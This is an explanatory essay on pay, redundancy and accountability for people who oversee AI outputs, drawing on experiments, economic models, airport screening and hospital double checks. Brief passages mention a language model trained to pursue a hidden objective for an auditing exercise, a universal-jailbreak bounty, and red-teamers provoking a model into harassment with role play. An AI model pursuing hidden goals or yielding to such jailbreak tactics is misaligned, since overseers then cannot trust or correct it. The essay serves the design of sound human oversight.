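Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer, but overall accuracy barely changed. Holstein and colleagues still report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, with a t statistic of 5.04. (A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 conventionally count as significant.) They also report an effect size, d, of 0.09, which means the gain is 9% of the typical spread between people. With 60 people in each group, t should be roughly d × √(60/2), or about 0.5,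 rather than 5.04.

The weighting in the test probably explains the tenfold discrepancy. Scores were more precise for people who finished more pictures, so the researchers weighted each person by n/(p(1 − p)), where n is the number of pictures finished and p is the person's score. Someone who gets 64% of 25 pictures right has a weight of about 109, and sixty such weights add up to about 6,500. These weights should only determine how much each person counts relative to the others, but a test that treats their sum as the number of people would produce a t of about 5.

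The drop in acceptance is still clear when the t-values are recalculated for 60 people per group, with t between 7 and 9, but the gain in overall accuracy is no longer statistically significant. In cases where people beat the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, but that gain has a t of about 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

The weighting also lowers the average acceptance rates in the two bonus groups, because it gives very large weights to people who almost never accepted the AI's answer. A plain average over the three types of picture gives acceptance rates of about 48%, 21% and 33%, and accuracy of 64%, 64% and 68%. The targeted bonus may well have helped, but a larger experiment would be needed to confirm it.

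Holstein and colleagues interpret the rise in matching answers as gaming: people chose to classify a picture, then copied the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Some participants admitted doing this. But people who classify a picture correctly on their own also match the AI when it is right, and people on the flat bonus classified many pictures that the AI had got right, so some of the rise is probably honest agreement. Similarly, an employer who pays for "independent" review could not tell from an approval alone whether the reviewer reached it on her own or copied it.

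### Why checking gets more expensive as AI improves

The AI in this experiment was wrong on about half the pictures. Overseers more often check systems that are nearly always right, and Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, have shown that this makes it harder to motivate them with pay. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their argument, a reviewer's effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so a reviewer paid for correct results can earn nearly all of the money without looking. The better the AI, the more her employer has to pay to make checking worthwhile for her.

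Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company might respond by delaying the better system, using it without a reviewer, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. They see more promise in systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because reviewers then know where to look for errors.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e). If the AI is wrong, she catches and corrects the error with probability q(e). Her final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses the error, so it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

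If she earns R for each correct answer, she chooses the effort that maximises R × [1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e). She keeps adding effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′ and c′ are the rates at which her catches and her costs rise with effort. In the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the condition becomes R × p = e, so the reward must be e/p. The left half of this table shows the reward needed to hold her effort at 0.5.

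| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Expected pay per task | Bonus per planted error corrected | Expected bonus per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | about 50 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | about 500 | 10 | 0.25 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer pays about 500 per task for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125. She corrects one error per 2,000 tasks, so the employer pays about a million per correction.

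More sophisticated pay rules don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues consider any rule that bases pay on the number of correct answers, including random spot checks, targets for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. If pay rises linearly with correct answers, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under other rules, if the reviewer doesn't mind risk, pay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower but still has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

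The proof assumes that pay never falls below zero, so the employer cannot fine a reviewer for a wrong answer. A salaried reviewer can lose her job, though, which works partly like a fine. The general proof also requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. In theory, an employer who changes the rule as the AI improves can do better. At an error rate of 0.1%, for example, it could pay 2,000 for a batch of 2,000 tasks only if every answer is right. In the model, a reviewer who makes full effort never misses an error and earns 1 per task, while one who makes no effort has a 13.5% chance of being paid. But the employer would have to know the right answer to all 2,000 tasks, and a real reviewer would lose the whole payment over one honest mistake.

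Some employers may stop paying for careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI makes minimal work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds and minimal work succeeds with probability q. If careful work takes effort c_H and minimal work takes effort c_L, both measured in money, a worker is careful only when her pay for success is at least (c_H − c_L)/(1 − q).

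Suppose the effort of careful work is equivalent, for a worker, to losing 4 in pay, and the effort of minimal work to losing 2. Careful work always succeeds, and minimal work succeeds 80% of the time. She will work carefully only if she is paid at least 10 for success, which is the difference in effort (2) divided by the difference in success rates (0.2). If an AI tool lowers the effort to 3.5 and 0.5, she needs 15. Her employer may prefer to pay her much less and accept failure in one case out of five. Fahn and colleagues find that this switch can leave both the worker and the firm worse off than before the tool arrived. They assume that AI reduces the effort of minimal work more than that of careful work, drawing on studies of jobs such as writing and customer support. The assumption is plausible for AI review, where approving a fluent summary takes seconds and tracing it back to the agent's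 log takes as long as ever.

### Planted test cases

Yin and colleagues propose making the reviewer's pay independent of the AI's error rate. The employer secretly plants errors in the AI's answers on a small share of tasks, ρ (rho), and pays a bonus, b, whenever the reviewer corrects one. The employer now controls how much her effort earns, and in the simple case above her effort settles at ρ × b. If 5% of tasks have planted errors, a bonus of 10 keeps her effort at 0.5 whatever the AI's error rate. She catches half of the planted errors, so the employer expects to pay bonuses of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 per task, plus the cost of creating the errors.

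A random spot check doesn't have the effect of a planted case, which works only because it contains an error. The AI will have been right in nearly every case that the employer picks at random.

Yin and colleagues tried the scheme on data from a US election survey and on protein data. For equally precise estimates, it cost roughly 80% less than other ways to collect labels in the survey and 70% less in the protein data. But the workers were simulations that followed the model's own equations, so the savings aren't evidence that people would respond this way.

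#### Can reviewers tell which cases are planted?

If reviewers can spot the planted cases, they can save their effort for those. Their incentive to check the other cases weakens gradually as they get better at guessing which are planted. In the example, a reviewer who thinks an ordinary case has a 4% chance of being planted, instead of 5%, reduces her effort from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can identify every planted case at a glance, her effort on the others falls to zero.

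Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made and somebody corrected. These look natural, but an employer can run out of them. Altering the AI's answers by hand or with software provides an unlimited supply, but the resulting errors may look odd. That matters less when errors are hard to find but easy to fix, as in proofreading, because even an artificial error then takes careful reading to find.

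Test cases are harder to plant for reviewers of AI agents, because an agent's log runs over many steps and a planted theft of data, for example, has to fit everything before it. The employer also has to make sure that the planted action does no harm if the reviewer approves it.

#### A bonus for hits can produce false alarms

In Yin and colleagues' model, the reviewer has to supply the right answer, so she can't earn the bonus by objecting to everything. Many overseers, though, only have to raise a flag. Suppose the chatbot reviewer from the first section, whose sensitivity (d′) was 2.48, sees 100 outputs, of which 5 are planted dangers and the rest are safe. She earns 10 for each planted danger she flags. If false alarms cost her nothing, her best strategy is to flag all 100 outputs.

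If her employer charged her for false alarms, she would do best to flag an output whenever 10 times the odds that it is dangerous exceeded the charge. With a charge of 0.5, signal detection theory predicts that she will miss about 10% of the planted dangers and flag 11% of the safe outputs. With a charge of 2, she will miss 24% and flag 4%. The higher charge raises her threshold for flagging but doesn't change her ability to recognise danger.

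#### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have used planted cases for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. Airports use the results to train and assess screeners. In 2016 Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analysed results from an Australian airport and found that when bags came through quickly, screeners caught fewer planted threats as a session went on.

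The airports' experience shows that an employer can plant cases in live work, at scale, without stopping the work. Planting cases may also reduce the prevalence effect, since a screener who regularly sees weapons has less reason to stop expecting them. Airports mostly use the system for feedback and assessment, so their experience doesn't test Yin and colleagues' bonus.

Another weakness of the method is that a library of threat images can only prepare screeners for threats its makers have thought of. In 2015 US news media reported that undercover testers had got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, more than a decade after the country's airports began to use projected threats. This was not a direct test of the software, because the testers hid some items on their bodies, where no X-ray image would show them.

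An AI company's planted cases would be at least as limited. If they come from past mistakes, they include only those that somebody caught, so reviewers practise on errors they could already find. Red teamers would have to invent cases for new kinds of failure, and keep doing so as models change.

#### When nobody knows the right answer

A launch adviser may have to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and there may be no agreed answer to compare her judgment with. Rewarding her for agreeing with other advisers wouldn't solve this, because they could all agree by accepting the company's conclusion without checking it.

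One way round this is to plant the problem in a model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth had less access to the model and its training data. An exercise like this can measure whether evaluators find a planted flaw, but not whether they would correctly judge how dangerous it is, which is the harder part of an adviser's job.

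### Bonuses for red teamers

Red teamers look for failures, which are usually easy to verify once found, so companies can pay them for results. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, and AI companies have copied them. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on ten forbidden questions. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. Their unsuccessful attempts were useful evidence that the safeguards were strong, but a bounty doesn't pay for unsuccessful attempts.

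When many people search at once, they also tend to find the same things. Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, reports two experiments, run with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet, on whether a bonus for novelty solves this problem. They hired 1,075 people through Prolific to provoke a small, weakly protected language model into writing harassment. Software scored each of the model's replies from 0 to 1 for harassment and for novelty, meaning how much its content differed from what others in the same group had already found.

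Some participants earned a bonus in proportion to their harassment score. Others earned one in proportion to harassment multiplied by novelty, and saw both scores as they worked. A reply that scored 0.9 for harassment and 0.3 for novelty would earn 90% of the full bonus under the simple scheme and 27% under the combined one. Lower pay could itself discourage people, so the second experiment scored novelty from 1 to 2, which made the combined scheme at least as generous as the simple one.

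The novelty bonus backfired in both experiments. The people who earned it scored lower on harassment multiplied by novelty, the measure that determined their pay. Their replies were less harassing and, on average, no more novel. They did try more varied inputs, and at most minimum levels of harassment, their replies above that level were also more varied. But they apparently couldn't aim for both harassment and novelty at once.

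Skill mattered more than the pay scheme. The better half of the participants produced nearly all the valuable results under either scheme. Most people relied on insults and hate speech, which rarely worked, and less often used role play and other indirect tactics that worked better. Walter and his co-authors advise companies to choose skilled testers, teach them effective tactics and set a minimum level of severity before rewarding novelty. Professional red teamers already know these tactics and might cope better with two goals than people who had spent about half an hour on the task.

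### When money displaces other motives

Many people attack language models without being paid. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on interviews with such people, describes some who treat it as a game, some who want material to post online and some who want to expose risks so that developers can remove them. Organised exercises have offered both monetary and non-monetary incentives, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by which kind they offered.

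Economists and psychologists have long debated whether payment weakens motives like these, an effect known as crowding out. One explanation is that people who receive a bonus begin to see the task as something they do for money. Another is that employees may take an offer of extra pay for honesty as a sign that their boss expects them to be dishonest.

In an experiment from 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test. All the students received a fee for taking part.

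| Extra pay per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| A tenth of a shekel | 23 |
| 1 shekel | 35 |
| 3 shekels | 34 |

People did worse with a tiny payment than with none. They did better with a larger payment, but tripling it brought no further improvement. If this holds for overseers, a token reward for each reported problem may be worse than either a larger reward or no reward.

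Bonuses may not affect all overseers in the same way. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that people who had received material rewards for an interesting task tended to spend less time on it once the rewards stopped. Critics found no such harm in dull tasks, where people have little enthusiasm to lose. A bonus is therefore less of a risk for someone who labels outputs all day than for a researcher who joined a safety team because she worries about the technology. In a 2014 review, Christopher Cerasoli and two colleagues found that incentives are the better predictor of how much people produce, while interest in the work is more closely linked to quality.

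People also respond to what happens to their work. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired about 2,500 online workers to label medical images. They told some that the images showed tumour cells and that the labels would help medical researchers. These workers labelled more images, though not more accurately. They told another group that nobody would use the labels, and those workers were less accurate, although their pay per image was the same. Reviewers at an AI company who get no reply when they flag a problem may be in the same position as this second group, whatever they are paid.

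### Rewarding what is easy to count

Most overseers work through a queue, look carefully at odd cases, write up patterns that nobody asked about and help colleagues. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs like this in 1991. When tasks compete for the same time and an employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. The employer may do better with a fixed salary, even though it doesn't reward any particular task.

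Fuhai Hong and three colleagues tested quantity bonuses with 126 workers in Chinese factories. Workers on a flat wage produced much more when offered a bonus, but the quality of their work fell sharply. The bonus barely changed the work of those already paid per piece. This matters for AI companies because most of their safety staff are on salaries, like the flat-wage workers, who responded most strongly.

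Employers usually measure a review team by the number of cases it closes. Robodebt's targets for debt notices also counted output, though no bonus was attached. Planting test cases lets an employer count the errors reviewers catch, which is a better measure. But a reviewer who is paid for each planted error they find still has less reason to spend an afternoon on a strange pattern that is too vague to be a planted error.

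### Equity, bonuses and promotion for safety staff

A launch adviser at an AI company makes few decisions, and the results may take years to appear, so her employer can't pay her per correct answer. Her income depends on her salary, perhaps an annual bonus, the value of her shares and her prospects of promotion.

The closest evidence on how such incentives affect professional judgement comes from banking. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper asked experienced loan officers in India to assess real past applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. Officers who were rewarded for good loans and penalised for bad ones examined the applications more thoroughly and made more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when their pay was delayed. Officers who were paid mainly for making loans, with little regard to how they turned out, rated the same loans as less risky.

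That last result is the most troubling for AI safety, because it suggests that incentives can change what people believe as well as what they recommend. An adviser who gains from a launch might sincerely conclude that the model is safe. Loan officers see many loans succeed or fail, which should limit this distortion. Launch advisers get far less feedback, so the distortion could be worse for them.

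#### Shares in the company

Equity gives almost everyone at a young AI company a stake in its growth. Suppose an adviser owns shares worth $2 million, and delaying a launch would reduce the company's value by 1%. If the company follows her advice to delay, she loses $20,000. For some employees, the stake is most of what they own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said the equity he had been prepared to give up was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

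Shares also give her a reason to prevent disasters, since a serious accident could ruin the company. But the most she can lose is the value of her shares, even if the harm to other people is many times larger. If she thinks a competitor would release a similar model anyway, she has even less reason, as a shareholder, to favor a delay.

Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied stock options at US companies that had misreported their finances. The companies granted more options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations. The study is observational, so something else about these companies may have kept employees quiet. But the result fits the idea that people hesitate to report a problem when doing so would reduce their own wealth.

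European banking law addresses part of this conflict by requiring banks to pay staff in control functions, such as risk management, for meeting the objectives of those functions, regardless of the performance of the business areas they control. An AI company could apply the same principle by not tying its safety staff's bonuses to revenue or launch dates. Shares are harder to handle. Paying safety staff entirely in cash removes the conflict, but if the company's value rises quickly, they end up much poorer than the engineers whose models they review, and good candidates may choose the engineering job. Outside assessors have a similar conflict when the company they assess pays their fees.

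#### Promotion

Promotion can influence overseers even where bonuses are small. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether inventions deserve patents, and they must complete a set amount of work. The office has treated experience mainly as a reason to expect speed, so it expects examiners to spend less time on each application after each promotion, and the most experienced did the quickest checks. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found in 2017 that after promotion, examiners cited less earlier work and granted more patents.

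A safety team could make a similar mistake by promoting people for the number of launches they support or evaluations they finish. It could instead ask senior colleagues to read a sample of each person's past assessments, including the reasons they gave at the time. This rewards careful judgement even when no accident has shown whether it was right, though the senior colleagues may overlook the same problems.

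#### Microsoft ties pay to security

Microsoft changed its executives' pay after a security failure. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts it hosted for the US government, and in April 2024 a federal review board blamed a series of avoidable errors and a weak security culture at the company. The following month Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine one third of the individual performance part of each leader's bonus. The company later made security a topic in every employee's performance review.

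This scheme gives an incentive to the people who set budgets and deadlines, which a bonus for reviewers can't do. But it relies on the board to judge progress, and a board can verify a completed milestone more easily than a sound decision to delay a product. Executives could meet every milestone and still overrule a reviewer who asks for more time, and their shares and other bonus criteria would give them reasons to do so.

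## Accountability and checking in teams

An employer who can't tell how carefully one reviewer works may add a second. Banks ask for two signatures on large payments, hospitals ask two nurses to check certain drugs, and the EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm a face-recognition match. Safety engineers call this human redundancy. The arithmetic that makes it persuasive assumes that neither person knows about the other.

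### What a second reviewer should add

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of dangerous outputs, and their misses are independent. Each misses 20%, so both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and together they catch 96%.

Having two reviewers check the same work is effective only if each tries as hard as she would alone. If sharing the job lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 60%, both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and the pair catches 84%. The employer then pays a second person for a gain of four percentage points.

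To do better than one reviewer, two reviewers also have to miss different outputs. If each catches 60% and they miss exactly the same ones, together they still catch only 60%, which is worse than one person who catches 80% alone. Complete overlap is unlikely, but some is normal because some problems are hard for everyone. For example, if half of the dangerous outputs are easy and both reviewers catch all of them, while each independently catches 60% of the hard ones, then each reviewer catches 80% overall. The pair catches 92%, compared with the 96% they would catch if all their misses were independent. Reviewers who had the same training, or who read the same AI-written summary of a case, will probably overlap more.

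A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of safe outputs and either can raise a flag, the pair flags 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of them. Among the 990 safe outputs in the first section's example, that means about 97 false alarms instead of 50.

A fair test therefore compares the pair with one reviewer who lowers her threshold until she also flags 9.75% of safe outputs. Signal detection theory predicts that she would catch about 88% of the dangerous ones, while two attentive, independent reviewers would catch 96%. But if each reviewer's catch rate slips to 60% and their false alarm rates stay the same, the pair catches only 84%, and their employer would do better to keep one careful reviewer and ask her to flag more readily.

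### Less effort when two people watch together

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when responsibility for a task is shared. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined the results of earlier studies in 1993 and found that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when they expect a colleague to do well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. A second reviewer who reads the same outputs as a trusted colleague, for a joint score, meets all three conditions.

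Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether sharing the job of supervising a machine affects how people check it. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and watched an automated system that diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation shared the monitoring, and that only the team's result would count.

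| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each person who shared the task | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |

If the partners had each checked as often as the people working alone, and chosen their checks independently, they would have covered about 95% of the diagnoses. The pairs covered slightly more than the roughly 83% expected from two people independently checking 59% each, so the loss came from reduced effort. People working alone checked a little more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked a little less.

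Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. The researchers also counted checks instead of errors caught, because the automated system never made a mistake.

Two later experiments measured errors and tested a remedy. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people again monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Half of those with partners learned that only the team's performance would count. Individually, they checked less and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. The other half, who expected individual feedback after the experiment, checked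 about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so their pairs outperformed single workers.

Participants would receive feedback only after the session, so expecting it was enough to remove the loafing. This timing also limits the finding, because a reviewer in a permanent job would soon notice if the promised feedback never came.

#### A NASA crew with a pilot and a co-pilot

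Skitka's second NASA experiment tested 144 students on the flight simulator from the first, 48 of them alone and 96 in two-person crews. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Crews and individuals missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

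Skitka's study shows that having a second person check isn't always enough, but it doesn't show why. The pilot flew the aircraft and pressed every button. The co-pilot was supposed to help watch the instruments, but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A co-pilot might therefore have loafed, been too busy to look, or noticed a problem and failed to tell the pilot in time. Skitka didn't measure how often either person checked the instruments.

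On many AI teams, an engineer may share responsibility for watching an agent while she writes her own code, and only her colleague may have permission to stop the agent. Counting her as a full second reviewer would be a mistake.

#### When more reviewers make things worse

Adding a third or fourth reviewer makes the problem worse if the reviewers all rely on each other. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites. As Cymek and colleagues summarise it, if each extra person reduces individual reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three still perform better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

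Suppose the reviewers in the example above start with a catch rate of 80%, and each addition to the team lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points.

| Reviewers | Each one catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 35% | 82% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |

Nobody has shown that effort falls this steadily, so the size at which a team becomes too large is unknown. Still, the calculation suggests a risk for a company that sends every safety report to a long list of people and assumes somebody will read it closely.

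### Checking one after the other

Reviewers often work in sequence, with one person examining a case and a colleague checking it later. The check is blind if the colleague doesn't see the first person's conclusion.

In 2022, Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey used a quality-control task in a simulated chemical plant to compare blind second checks with checks in which the second partner could see the first partner's ratings. According to Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, neither partner loafed when the check was blind. When the second partner could see the ratings of a highly reliable first partner, the second checked much less and found fewer defects, but the first did not loaf. In both arrangements, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

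Participants in those experiments had other tasks to do at the same time. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people had a single task, which was to search 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E. The E was hard to tell from a harmless F, and only one image in ten contained a target. In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone, as first inspector or as second inspector, and the check was blind. In the second, with 57 people, the second inspector saw red marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but were made by a script. The script marked every target correctly for three quarters of the session and then marked none.

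| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, blind | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Targets found, marks visible (last quarter) | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Seconds per image, marks visible | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| False alarms in the session, marks visible | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The blind pairs found 71% of the targets, more than the 64% expected from two independent people who each find 40%. But they also raised more false alarms, 3.0 in the session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

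When marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, so the evidence for loafing is weaker here than in the chemical plant. This may be because people loaf more when other work competes for their attention. The second inspectors raised very few false alarms, which suggests that they had set a higher threshold for marking anything their partner had left unmarked. The first inspectors spent longer than people working alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), perhaps because they expected a colleague to see their work.

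Pairs did about equally well whether or not the check was blind. But Cymek created these pairs by combining the results of people who had never interacted, and the second inspectors had learned to trust a script rather than a person who makes mistakes. A real second inspector could also have removed some of her partner's false alarms, which the combined score does not account for.

Second reviewers seem to relax more when they believe their partner is good. Cymek describes an experiment in which people checked documents for errors after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first person was highly reliable, but not if that person was less reliable. In another experiment, inspectors of copper parts were told that their partner was very experienced, but then saw that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws. They did no worse than inspectors who were told nothing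 about their partner's experience. An employer may therefore lose the most from open double checks when the first reviewer is excellent.

#### A robot as the first inspector

An AI tool that filters outputs before a person sees them acts as a first inspector. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The rest believed that a robot arm in the same room had inspected the boards first, and they could see its marks. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter.

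People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, compared with 3.30 for people working after the robot. Yet the second group spent as much time on each board, uncovered as much of its surface with the mouse, and reported feeling just as responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that these participants looked at the defects without taking them in.

The finding needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment, because the reported p-value of 0.029 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. If it holds, employers will have trouble measuring the effect. They can easily record how long a reviewer spends on each output and whether she scrolls to the end, but in this experiment neither record would have shown that people were missing more defects.

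It is also unclear whether the students were loafing or trusted a machine that had been right for an hour. Skitka's first experiment found similar misses with an automated aid that nobody called a teammate. The remedy depends on the cause. Individual feedback addresses loafing, but a person who believes the machine misses nothing may need to see examples of its mistakes.

### Double checks in hospitals

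Laboratory tasks like these make up much of the evidence on AI oversight generally. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the field as split between conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, with little known about what overseers do on the job. Hospitals have used double checks in real work for decades, though their records provide less clear evidence than an experiment would.

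*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. The error rate fell by 29%, but a hospital would need about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically. A hospital might still think double checks are worth the time for certain drugs, because a dangerous dose can kill someone.

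A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors. Most of the studies it covered hadn't defined an independent check or recorded whether nurses carried one out, so it's unclear whether double checking fails or nurses rarely do it properly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, reports that some nurses verify a dose independently while others confirm what a colleague has just told them. A completed form looks the same in both cases. Nurses are less likely to follow the procedure when they are interrupted, have a high workload, have no second nurse available or believe the check is unnecessary.

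Studies of mammography have also had mixed results. According to Cymek's 2024 review, some found that two radiologists detect slightly more cancers than one, some found no difference, and one found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. In a study that compared blind with open second readings, blind readings detected marginally more cancers but produced slightly more false alarms. Radiologists are trained specialists who look for rare targets in real cases, so their work is closer to AI oversight than a student's search for letters is. However, their targets are well defined, which isn't true of every dangerous AI output.

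### Answering for results and answering for reasons

Individual feedback helped in Cymek's experiments because participants expected somebody to look at their individual work. Accountability means that person can also demand an explanation and reward or penalise the reviewer.

An employer can hold a reviewer accountable for outcomes, by asking whether harm followed from her decisions, or for her process, by asking what she read, which evidence she weighed and why she decided as she did. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in laboratory experiments in 1996. People made better judgements when they expected to justify how they had reached them, but accountability for the outcome didn't help.

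Whether process accountability works depends on the audience and on when people learn they will be held accountable. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their views towards it. If they have already committed to a view, they look for arguments to defend it.

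A launch adviser who explains her reasoning to the executive in charge of the product knows what the executive wants. She would probably think harder if she knew, before opening the test results, that she would have to explain her reasoning to a reviewer with no stake in the launch date.

#### Pilots who felt accountable

The accountability an employer announces may differ from the accountability a person feels. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots simulated flights in which automated systems made errors. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect on the number of errors those pilots made.

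Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors, whichever group they had been in. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier summary of this work, reports the same pattern among students.

Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only after the experiment, so it doesn't prove that feeling accountable causes people to check more. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments. Pilots might also have described themselves as accountable afterwards because they remembered checking carefully. Memory was unreliable in this study, as pilots tended to recall seeing cues that they had expected but that had not been there.

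Imposed accountability did reduce automation bias in students. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of this bias than students who did not. Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator for their passengers' lives, so being told by a researcher that they were accountable may have added little. Students in a laboratory start with almost no accountability, so imposing it has more room to help.

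If that explanation is right, an employer would gain most from imposing accountability on people who now have very little, such as contract raters whose work nobody discusses with them. A safety researcher who already worries about a model's dangers might respond more like the pilots. But no experiment has compared these two groups, and the pilot study might have been too small to detect a modest effect.

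### When harm is rare or comes late

Outcome accountability is hard to apply in AI oversight because most misses never lead to visible harm, and some lead to it only years later. A reviewer's record is therefore weak evidence of how carefully she works.

Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 outputs a month, 10 of them dangerous. The careful one misses 2 of the dangerous outputs and the careless one misses 6. Suppose also that one in 50 of these missed outputs causes harm that the company hears about.

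| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs missed in three months | 6 | 18 |
| Expected number of known incidents | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Chance of a clean record after three months | 89% | 70% |
| Chance of a clean record after a year | 62% | 24% |

After three months, most careless reviewers still have a clean record, and about one careful reviewer in nine has had an incident. A manager who rewards clean records would mostly be rewarding luck. The problem is worse for launch advisers, who make few decisions. When the company follows their advice to withhold a model, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have done harm.

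Holding people accountable for outcomes can work well when results are plentiful. In a ten-month forecasting tournament that Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2017, more than a thousand people predicted world events. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Every question had a definite answer, and the forecasters learned it within months. An employer can create similar conditions for output reviewers by planting test cases, but can't do so for most launch decisions.

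#### Flagging to stay out of trouble

When harm becomes public, managers may punish the reviewer who let it through. Other reviewers then have good reason to protect themselves by flagging anything doubtful.

The size of the effect depends on how much worse a miss is for the reviewer than a false alarm. The chatbot reviewer from the first section, who catches 8 of 10 dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 50 of 990 safe ones, behaves as if a miss were about 37 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose her company dismisses a colleague over a miss, and she now treats a miss as 1,000 times as bad. Signal detection theory predicts that she'll catch nearly all the dangerous outputs but flag about 375 of the safe ones.

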